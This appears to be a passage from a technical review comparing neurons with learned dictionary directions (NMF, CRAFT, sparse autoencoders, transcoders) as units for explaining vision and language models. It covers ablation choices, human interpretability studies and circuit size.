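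This removes 2.6 units, although only 2 come from d₁. The other 0.6 came from d₂, whose contribution to the activations should still be (0.6, 0.8) but is now (0, 0.8). Recomputing the non-negative code gives d₂ a weight of 0.64, down from 1.

The other way is to subtract the element multiplied by its code:

a − 2d₁ = (2.6, 0.8) − (2, 0) = (0.6, 0.8)

This leaves exactly d₂. Suppose the class logit is 2a₁ − a₂, which has the gradient (2, −1) used above. The logit starts at 4.4 and falls to 0.4 after subtraction, so d₁ has an effect of 4, which matches its relevance. Projection lowers the logit from 4.4 to −0.8, which would suggest an effect of 5.2. The extra 1.2 is the effect of d₂ through neuron 1.

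Subtraction is the right operation for measuring what this dictionary element contributes, but it leaves a reading of 0.6 along d₁, so a neuron in the next layer that takes input only from neuron 1 still receives a nonzero input. To test what happens when nothing can be read along d₁, projection is the right choice.

Since d₁ lies along the axis of neuron 1, projecting out d₁ sets neuron 1 to zero. A neuron and a dictionary element can therefore be the same vector and still have different ablation effects, because ablating the neuron removes everything that passes through it, while ablating the element removes only the part that the dictionary assigns to it.

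The codes of the other elements should also stay fixed during removal. If we removed d₁ from the dictionary and refitted the original activations with d₂ alone, the code for d₂ would rise from 1 to 2.2, and d₂ would then represent part of what was supposed to be removed. When Fel and colleagues delete concepts, they avoid this by setting some of the weights to zero and keeping the others fixed.

### The part the dictionary leaves out

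Dictionaries usually reproduce the activations only approximately, so the complete equation is

a = Dz + e

where z is the code and e is the reconstruction error. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for this error and describe it as largely unexploited. Their own method avoids the problem by not trying to reconstruct the activations at all.

An ablation has to treat the error the same way before and after it removes an element. In the earlier chain-saw example, the engine element was (1, 0, 1), the vegetation element was (0, 1, 1), and the logit was neuron 3's activation plus half of neuron 1's. For the activations (2, 1, 2), the best code is about (1.67, 0.67) and the error is about (0.33, 0.33, −0.33). The table shows the logit with and without the engine element.

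| Treatment of the error | Logit with engine | Logit without engine | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it both times | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Leave it out both times | 3.17 | 0.67 | 2.50 |
| Keep it only before the removal | 3.00 | 0.67 | 2.33 |

The last row underestimates the effect because leaving out the error raises the logit by 0.17, which offsets some of the drop from removing the engine. This mistake happens whenever someone compares the network's original output with its output on a reconstruction that lacks one element.

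The first two rows agree because the logit in this example is linear. In a real network, the later layers may respond differently to the reconstructed activations, so keeping the error is safer. The two outputs then differ only because of the removed element. Fel and colleagues leave the error out of both their deletion tests and their Sobol indices. They treat all the elements consistently, but their results strictly describe a network that runs on reconstructed activations.

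In an attribution, the error should get its own score. The gradient of the logit is (0.5, 0, 1), so the engine contributes 2.50, vegetation 0.67 and the error −0.17, which add up to the logit of 3. Without the error's score, the total would be 3.17. The size of the error doesn't show how important it is, because a dictionary could explain 90% of the variance in a layer and still miss a small signal that determines the class.

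### What an adapted method has to specify

Explaining directions requires specifying which set of directions to use, how to compute each direction's value from the activations, how to differentiate that value, how to remove a direction, and what happens to the error. The table compares four kinds of unit.

| | Neurons | Orthogonal basis | NMF dictionary | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
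| Directions | the layer's own axes | as many as neurons, at right angles | learned, without negative entries | learned, often more than neurons |
| Read-out | activation | dot product | non-negative least squares | encoder |
| Derivative | backpropagation | backpropagation | implicit differentiation | backpropagation |
| Removal | set to zero | project out | subtract code × element | subtract code × element |
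| Error | none | none | keep it and score it | keep it and score it |

For neurons, the architecture determines almost all of these choices, although researchers must still choose whether to replace an activation with zero or its average. For the learned dictionaries, researchers must make the choice in each row of the table, and each can change the result. If they report only that they "ablated" the direction (1, 0) in the two-neuron example, the effect on the logit could be 4 or 5.2.

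## Fair comparison in vision: what studies with people show

An explanation is useful only if people understand it, so several researchers have tested whether people find neurons or directions easier to understand. Such a study tests the choice of unit only if everything else is equal. Otherwise the directions might do better because, for example, they come from a later layer or the researchers kept only the best ones.

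| What should be equal | Can researchers make it equal? |
|---|---|
| Layer | yes |
| Number of units | yes, by showing people equally many of each |
| Selection of units | yes, by applying the same rule to both |
| Labels and data used to find the units | no, because neurons need neither |
| Influence on the output | roughly, by comparing attributions or ablation effects |
| Explanation procedure | mostly, though a dictionary element needs a code where a neuron has an activation |
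| Task | yes |

The number of candidates matters as well as the number of units shown. Suppose that 5% of units, whether neurons or dictionary elements, are easy to understand. A layer of 256 neurons has about 13 such units, and a dictionary of 2,560 elements has 128. If researchers showed people the best 50 of each, the dictionary would look much better, although a typical element is no easier to understand than a typical neuron.

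Researchers cannot match neurons and directions on the data used to find them, but how much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that learned directions give people better explanations, fitting them to data is part of the method, and a fair test only needs new images. If the claim is that the network itself organises its concepts along those directions, researchers also need a control, such as directions that the same algorithm finds in an untrained network. As described earlier, Klindt and colleagues found that k-means directions beat neurons even in an untrained network.

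### A matching test for neurons

Most of the human evidence comes from variations on one test, which Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). As Colin and colleagues describe it, a participant sees one set of images that strongly activate a neuron and another set that hardly activate it. The participant then tries to pick which of two new images also strongly activates the neuron, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

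Borowski and colleagues used the test to compare explanations of neurons in InceptionV1, and found that natural images helped people more than synthetic ones. In a related study from the same year, participants predicted how an intervention, such as covering part of an image, would change a neuron's activation. Synthetic images helped with this, but hardly more than natural ones.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then used the test to compare nine networks in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 80 units in each network and found that larger networks weren't easier to understand. ResNet50 scored 83%.

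Testing people is expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with a program. The program measures how similar each new image looks to the two sets and estimates the probability of the right choice. This probability, averaged over many trials, is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score, which correlates strongly with human results. According to Colin and colleagues, the study found that most models have many interpretable units, and that models differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable ones they have.

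All these comparisons judge a network by its neurons. But the AlexNet experiment showed that rotating a layer's axes can make them much less interpretable without changing what the network computes. So a network could score low because its concepts don't line up with its neurons, even if people would understand the concepts.

### Pairing each neuron with a dictionary element

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for three online experiments that applied the matching test to both neurons and dictionary elements. They analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the attention checks and met the other criteria. Each person completed 40 trials and saw only one kind of unit.

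The first two experiments used 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50, and the third used 80 neurons from 11 layers of VGG16. To find a partner for each neuron, the researchers took the 300 ImageNet validation images that activated it most. They ran CRAFT on the activations of the neuron's layer for these images, which gave a dictionary of ten elements, and kept the element that was strongest in the most images.

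Each neuron also had a pool of images, made up of the 2,500 that activated it most and the 400 that activated it least. The researchers ranked this pool by activation for the neuron and by the strength of the element for its partner. They then drew nine images from the top 150 for one panel and nine from the bottom 20 for the other. The layer, number of units, task and image pool were therefore the same for both.

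They also checked whether the elements influenced the network's output as much as the neurons did, using the attribution described earlier (activation times the rate at which the class logit changes). In ResNet50, the average difference within pairs was 0.0002 in favour of the elements, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). In VGG16, the elements were slightly more important, by 0.002 on average (p = 0.001). The researchers didn't select the pairs for equal importance, so this check only compares averages. In ResNet50, the standard deviation of the differences was nine times their average, so the two units in a given pair could differ considerably.

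People did better with dictionary elements in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Neurons | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 |

These differences are larger than they look because people can score 50% by guessing. If someone recognises the pattern in a fraction r of trials and guesses on the rest, their accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. Under this simple model, people in the second experiment recognised the pattern in about 70% of trials with elements and 52% with neurons.

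### Answering by elimination

The second and third experiments used matched categories because people can pass the original test without understanding the unit. In one trial from the first experiment, the images that hardly activated the neuron made it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect monkeys. That was enough to find the right answer, although it was hard to say what the images that did activate the neuron had in common.

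To make this harder, Colin and colleagues searched the 400 images at the bottom of the ranking for nine with the same ImageNet labels as the nine strongly activating images. If there weren't enough, they matched images by broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped from both conditions.

When the categories were matched, the advantage of dictionary elements in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. If elimination had caused the advantage, it should have shrunk, so this is good evidence that people weren't just finding it easier to rule out the wrong image. However, Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that matching had only partly solved the problem.

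Members of the same group later measured how often people answer correctly by elimination alone. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used the original test but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

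This makes it hard to compare scores between models. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. But a model with a higher baseline also has less room to improve. Dividing the gain by the room left gives

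(83 − 60.0) / (100 − 60.0) = 0.575

(80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 0.569

so the two models are practically tied. The original ranking is unreliable, but so is its reversal.

The baselines also apply only to the original test with neurons. Dictionary elements could have a higher baseline, for instance if their least activating images look more alike and so are easier to rule out. Repeating the control with elements and matched categories would show how much of the gap in the earlier experiments remains.

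### An advantage built into the pairs

Even without elimination, the pairing gives dictionary elements some advantage. Colin and colleagues didn't select the neurons, but they chose each element from ten candidates. They picked the candidate that was most often strongest, which seemed to them the least biased option. They decided against a random choice because some of the ten might represent only noise, and against the most important element because they hadn't selected the neurons for importance.

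It is a reasonable option, but it gives the element an easier test than the neuron. Consider a neuron whose most activating images are 60% dog noses and 40% metal poles. A panel of nine would typically contain five or six noses and three or four poles. If CRAFT separates the two patterns, the most common element represents noses, and its panel contains only noses. People will find this panel more coherent, but it leaves out 40% of what the neuron responds to. A full explanation would need both elements, so people would have to learn two patterns instead of one.

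The experiments therefore suggest that the images that activate a neuron often contain a more coherent subset, and that CRAFT can find a direction for it. This is a narrower claim than "directions are easier to understand than neurons". We would expect this result if many neurons are polysemantic, but also if CRAFT simply grouped similar images, whether or not the network treated them as one concept. The importance check helps distinguish these explanations, because it suggests that the later layers are sensitive to these directions.

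Controls could help separate these possibilities. Colin and colleagues compared CRAFT elements only with neurons, not with random directions or with principal components fitted to the same 300 images. If principal components had done as well as CRAFT elements, the advantage would come from fitting a direction to the images rather than from anything specific to CRAFT. Researchers could also give neurons the same choice by picking, from ten neurons, the one that is most often strongest on those images.

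The elements and neurons were also fitted to different images. The 300 images used to fit an element were all in the pool of 2,900 from which the researchers drew the test images. They probably made up much of the element's top 150, since they are the images the element was supposed to describe. The neurons came from a network trained on ImageNet's training images, not on these validation images. Fitting each dictionary on half of the images and testing people on the other half would remove the elements' advantage.

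Each dictionary also describes only the images that activate one neuron. Eighty neurons gave 80 separate dictionaries, which don't form a single set of units for explaining a whole layer. Sparse autoencoders trained on a layer's activations for all inputs have to represent many more patterns at once, and their elements might be easier or harder to understand. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for whole layers to future research.

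### Depth and the ranking of networks

In both networks, people did better with dictionary elements from deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of dictionaries increases with depth.

This conclusion is plausible but less certain than it sounds, because a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. With 80 units of each kind, a rough calculation that treats the two sets as independent gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference between the correlations in ResNet50 and p ≈ 0.34 in VGG16. A better test would subtract each neuron's accuracy from its partner's and check whether that difference grows with depth.

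Using dictionary elements instead of neurons also changed how the two networks compared. With neurons, people scored 76.2% for ResNet50 and 77.1% for VGG16, not a significant difference. With dictionary elements, they scored higher for ResNet50, 85.1% to 81.5%. VGG16 had scored higher on the Machine Interpretability Score, which uses neurons, 89.27% to 87.40%.

Colin and colleagues explain this by how closely each network's concepts line up with its neurons. They measured the alignment of a dictionary element d in a layer of p neurons as

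H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's entries (none of which are negative) and ‖d‖₂ is its length. An element that uses only one neuron has a score of 1, and an element that uses all neurons equally has a score of 0. In the two-neuron example, (1, 0) scores 1 and (0.6, 0.8) scores about 0.03.

The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer with 256 neurons, an element spread evenly over 100 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. The difference is statistically clear but small, and typical elements in both networks are far from being single neurons.

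ResNet50's lower score doesn't show that it has more superposition, because a layer can spread concepts over several neurons without superposition, as in the earlier example with wheels and fur. Colin and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that ResNet50 exhibits greater superposition, but in another they write only that its lower alignment is consistent with "more distributed and potentially more superposed representations".

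Klindt and colleagues provide independent support for the idea that a layer can be more interpretable than its individual neurons suggest. They used their automated index to split the 256 neurons in their ResNet50 layer into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, then fitted k-means directions to each half separately. The directions scored higher than the neurons in both halves, and the two sets of directions scored about equally well. So neurons that look uninterpretable one at a time may jointly contain as much coherent structure as the others, at least according to that index.

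The new ranking is less secure. Colin and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals and tests across participants, which shows whether other people would get similar results on the same units, but not whether another 80 neurons and their partners would give the same ranking. Suppose accuracy varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error would then be about 1.7 points for an average over 80 units and about 2.4 points for the difference between two such averages, so ResNet50's lead of 3.6 points would be only 1.5 standard errors. The 8.9-point advantage for dictionary elements in ResNet50 is much less vulnerable to this problem, partly because it is larger and partly because each element is paired with a neuron.

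### Principal components against neurons

Researchers have tested principal components, as well as CRAFT, against neurons in studies with people. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, first posted in 2020 and published in 2025) compares the two in every layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. There are no more principal components than neurons, so the comparison avoids the problem of an oversized dictionary.

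Dey and colleagues explained each unit with a sequence of image patches that shows how inputs change from one end of the unit's range to the other. Twenty-two participants saw two versions of each sequence, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and were asked to pick the one that changed coherently. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The gap was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

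This task covers the whole range of a unit's activations, whereas the matching test uses only the top and bottom. That is an advantage, because a neuron's most activating images account for little of its effect. But the task may favour units with a wide range, since the patches at the two ends will probably look very different and the correct order will be easy to see. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, so part of their advantage could come from larger differences between the patches rather than from a clearer concept.

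Dey and colleagues also measured completeness, meaning how much of a layer's behaviour a set of units accounts for. In the first fully connected layer, the first 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance in the activations. Explaining as much with neurons required 2,782 of the layer's 4,096.

No set of directions can explain more variance than the same number of top principal components, so this comparison favors components by construction. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the first component has a variance of 1.9 and explains 95% of the total, while either neuron alone explains 50%. The comparison of 42 with 2,782 is a useful measure of how far the layer's main directions of variation are from its neuron axes, but it isn't evidence that people can understand the layer by studying 42 components.

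Ablation is a better test, because the later layers might not use a direction with high variance. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons. However, this comparison doesn't control for the size of the change, and each of those components accounts for more of the variance than a neuron does. Removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer takes out 80% of the variance, while removing 42 neurons takes out far less.

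Someone who has time to study only 42 units may not care about this, because the 42 largest components account for more of the layer than any 42 neurons could. Dey and colleagues recommend a basis such as principal components for networks like AlexNet for this reason and because of the results of the user study. But the most important components can be better than the most important neurons even if the hundreds of smaller components are worse.

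This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that people understood principal components much less well than NMF directions, since principal components may be easier to understand than neurons but harder than NMF directions. Dey and colleagues' study design was also more favourable to principal components. They used activations from before the nonlinearity, which can be negative, so the negative side of a component is more likely to mean something, and they showed people both ends of each component.

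The combined ranking of NMF first, principal components second and neurons third is only a guess, because each study used different networks, layers and tasks. A gap measured on one task can't be added to a gap measured on another.

### Tasks without a wrong image to rule out

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the forced choice with two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating an answer. In both, participants study an explanation of a dictionary element: a synthetic image, nine natural images that strongly activate the element, and heatmaps showing where it is active in them. In the localisation task, participants click where the element should be active in a new image. In the description task, they write what the element represents and rate their confidence.

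Colin and colleagues used these tasks to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which people adapt to many different tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the last layer (the penultimate layer for the two supervised models). They used the same 559 images for every model and selected the three elements that contributed most to the model's prediction on each image. This is better than sampling elements at random, because many elements in a large dictionary may hardly ever affect predictions, and it means that the explanations cover the same task for every model.

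A click can't simply count as right or wrong, since an element may be active in a small spot or across most of the image. The researchers therefore convert each click to a score between 0 and 1. If p is the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m is the share with a lower value than the average, the score for a click above the average is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

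and for a click below the average it is 0.5 × p / m. For an element active in a small spot, m might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.9 scores 0.75.

The researchers' chance level of 0.5 is the score for clicking on a pixel of average activation. Someone who clicked at random would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.5 if m is 0.5 but 0.35 if m is 0.8. The score is therefore biased against elements that are active in small spots. This bias doesn't explain the researchers' finding that models with more local activations were easier to understand, because it would lower those models' scores.

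They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the localisation score as a percentage. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images according to a version of CLIP, and its chance level is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
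|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localisation, plausibility and agreement. A model's interpretability didn't correlate with its performance on other tasks, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last in localisation and agreement, so asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing them.

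The heatmaps are only an estimate of where an element is active, but scoring the clicks with a different kind of heatmap ranked the models in broadly the same order. The dependence on sparse autoencoders is harder to assess. A low score for DINOv2 could mean that its concepts are hard to understand, or that the autoencoder didn't find them. In the experiments on archetypal dictionaries described earlier, retraining an autoencoder of the same type on DINOv2 gave a substantially different dictionary.

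The study also doesn't test whether dictionary elements are better than neurons. Colin and colleagues leave neurons out because they think neurons are often polysemantic and expect sparse autoencoders to recover directions that each correspond to one concept. But both tasks work for any unit with a heatmap, and the selection rule works for any unit with an attribution. Researchers could therefore give people the same tasks for the three most important neurons and the three most important elements for each image. Unlike the comparison of matched pairs in ResNet50 and VGG16, this one wouldn't need a separate dictionary for each neuron.

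## Fair comparison in language models: neurons against learned features

Few comparisons of neurons and directions in language models involve people. Researchers usually have a program score how well each unit can be described, or they count how many units it takes to account for a behaviour. For several years the results favoured learned dictionaries. Since 2025, neurons have done about as well in several comparisons and better in some.

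### Two dictionaries for transformers

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations x in two steps:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂z + b₂

The rows of W₁ are detecting directions, z is the code, and the columns of W₂ are the dictionary elements, which SAE researchers call features. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′ plus a penalty on the total size of the code. For the earlier activations (3, 4), the penalty is lower with the element (0.6, 0.8), whose code is 5, than with the neuron axes, whose codes add up to 7.

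A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. A researcher can then run the model with the transcoder in place of the block.

An MLP block already works much like this. Its output is a sum over neurons,

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is neuron i's activation and wᵢ is the column of the down-projection that the neuron writes to the residual stream. So every block comes with a dictionary that reconstructs its output exactly. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should evaluate this built-in dictionary before training another. A learned dictionary usually has more elements, with fewer of them active at once, and it has to earn the extra cost and the reconstruction error that come with it.

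### The early case for learned features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) made the case for SAEs using a one-layer transformer, in which it found interpretable elements such as one for DNA sequences. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million elements on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

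One element responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed the element's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output in a way that fits its name, at least when its activation is far above its normal range.

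Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered neurons. They calculated the correlation between each of a random sample of elements from the smallest dictionary and every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the elements, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random elements and 100 random neurons and use the descriptions to predict their activations on new text. The elements were significantly more interpretable on average.

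Because the sampling was random, the dictionary's size gave it no advantage. But the features came from the residual stream and the neurons from the MLP blocks. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a direction there can easily lack a matching neuron even if the neurons are interpretable. The sampling also gave every unit equal weight, regardless of how often it was active or how it affected the output.

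Automated scoring soon became standard. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline in which language models describe SAE elements and test the descriptions. They introduced five ways to score a description with less compute. One scores the effects of intervening on an element, which captured some elements that the other methods missed. Later papers commonly cite this work for the claim that learned features score as more interpretable than neurons.

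Not every learned element is interpretable, though. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, reports that about 10% of sampled elements had no discernible pattern. The program that rated them used only the 20 pieces of text that activated each element most, so this figure provides little evidence about weaker activations.

### A small circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and learned features by counting how many of each it takes to explain a simple behaviour, subject-verb agreement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and counterparts such as "The parent", which should continue with "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does". They measured m, the logit of the correct verb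 form minus the logit of the wrong one.

A circuit is a small set of units that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To find one, the researchers calculated each unit's attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring units. They tested the circuit on 40 other pairs with two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the whole model − m₀)

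Here m₀ is the value of m when all the units are replaced with their average activations. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with all the units replaced, 4.6 with only the circuit intact, and 1.2 with only the circuit replaced. The faithfulness is then 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 and the completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so completeness should be low, despite its name. A circuit can be faithful without being complete if other units do the same job when it is removed.

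Earlier circuit studies found that circuits made of neurons had to be far larger than circuits made of SAE elements, but they counted the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and it writes the vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The block's output is then (1, −1, 1, 1). Representing this output takes one MLP activation but four output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 coordinates, and one neuron can affect all of them. Unlike the MLP activations, these coordinates are not a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be sparse.

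When Arora and colleagues used the MLP activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE elements, but neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits.

The attribution method accounted for the rest. The researchers had used integrated gradients, which averages a unit's gradient over several steps between the two sentences of a pair. They replaced it with RelP, which treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number. Llama's MLP uses SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. An input of 2 gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so input times gradient would credit the input with 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP holds the 0.88 fixed and credits the input with 1.76. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP gives each half the credit so that the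 product isn't counted twice.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. SAEs trained on the MLP output improved only slightly, and those trained on the residual stream did not improve. RelP changed only how the units were selected, and the final test still used the original model.

The comparison is fair in most respects, since both kinds of unit were tested on the same model and sentences, with the same ablation. The SAEs had more candidate units, with 32,768 elements each compared to 14,336 neurons in each MLP block, and their circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a unit. But choosing between two verb forms in short template sentences is an easy task, and units that suffice for it may not suffice for rarer or more complicated behaviour.

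A small circuit may also be hard to understand. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups earlier researchers had found with transcoders in a different model. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not.

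A single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is strong evidence that some neurons have an interpretable role, but it leaves 234 of the 257 neurons without one. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons inside transcoders

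A transcoder is a dictionary trained to imitate an MLP block, so if neurons work so well, it might learn to copy them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder elements are such copies.

In recent language models a neuron is slightly more complicated than a weighted sum followed by ReLU. It computes two readings of its input, a gate g and a second reading u, and its activation is σ(g) × u, where σ is a function such as SiLU. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is roughly the product gu. If W_g and W_u are the two reading vectors, the activation then changes with the input along

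u W_g + g W_u

With g = 3 and u = 3, this is 3(W_u + W_g). With g = 3 and u = −3, it is 3(W_u − W_g), and the activation is negative. So the neuron detects one direction when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count it as two units, one for each sign. A researcher who treats both signs as one unit could mistake the neuron for one that mixes unrelated concepts.

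A transcoder element counts as a "neuron feature" if both its detecting direction and its producing direction closely match those of one neuron. In most analyses, the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in a space with 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so these matches can't be accidents. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features usually made up a small part of the dictionary but were active much more often than other elements. The table shows some of the results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model.

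| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (wider transcoder) | 16.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

The difference between the columns helps reconcile some earlier findings. Ye and colleagues report that most transcoder elements have no similar neuron, and suggest that transcoders may be inventing features. Most elements in this table have no matching neuron either, but the minority that have one account for more than half of the activations in four of the five models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also counted each element once, however often it was active, to get its 82%. That figure is for the residual stream, which Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study, so their result doesn't refute it.

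A neuron feature copies its neuron imperfectly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the feature typically fired on only part of the text that activated its neuron, about a third as often. The transcoder may therefore keep a neuron's clearest activations and drop the rest.

### Which elements come back?

Neurons and learned features can also be compared on stability, which dictionaries in vision lacked. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an element as recurring if the other transcoder had one with similar detecting and producing directions.

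With a dictionary of about 32,000 elements, 9,800 recurred, of which 7,600 were neuron features. About 94% of the neuron features recurred, compared with only about 9% of the other elements. With a million elements, 22,000 recurred, and slightly fewer than half of those were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 32 times larger therefore little more than doubled the number of recurring elements.

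Copies of the same neuron should resemble each other, since the neuron doesn't change between runs, so the more informative result is that other elements rarely recur. But this result comes from transcoders the researchers trained themselves, which differ from the public ones. Neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of their activations, and a change in the training procedure might also change which elements recur. In transcoders with another activation function, JumpReLU, the researchers found a substantial number of recurring elements that were not neuron features, but didn't investigate them.

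Two further tests suggest that many of the remaining elements depend on how training starts. In one type of transcoder, the detecting directions of neuron features ended up unrelated to their random starting points, while those of other elements kept a median similarity of 0.48. Most active elements in the JumpReLU version moved a long way, so this pattern doesn't hold for transcoders in general. In the second test, a transcoder's detecting directions started at neurons instead of at random. The share at least moderately aligned with a neuron after training (a similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. The same block therefore has two very different dictionaries that describe it about equally well, one made up mostly of neurons.

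Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the real block respond to small changes in their input. They measured the similarity between the two Jacobians, the tables of rates at which each output changes with each input. In layer 22, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for all the other elements together.

This suggests that the other elements describe the block's output without reproducing how the block computes it. However, the measure suits neurons, because the block's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. It also covers only small changes, so an element could still help predict what happens when a researcher removes a concept completely.

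### Predicting the output and rebuilding the activations

A transcoder can approximate a block's output closely and still disrupt the model's predictions. Suppose the true output is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. An approximation of (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1 but loses the number those layers use, while (6, 1) has a squared error of 16 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

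Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token, usually between 32 and 128 per layer, and set the others to zero. Pruning alone did badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the squared error was larger than the variance of the activations, so predicting the average would have been better. They then trained a matrix for each layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. The activations were still reconstructed less accurately than with transcoders.

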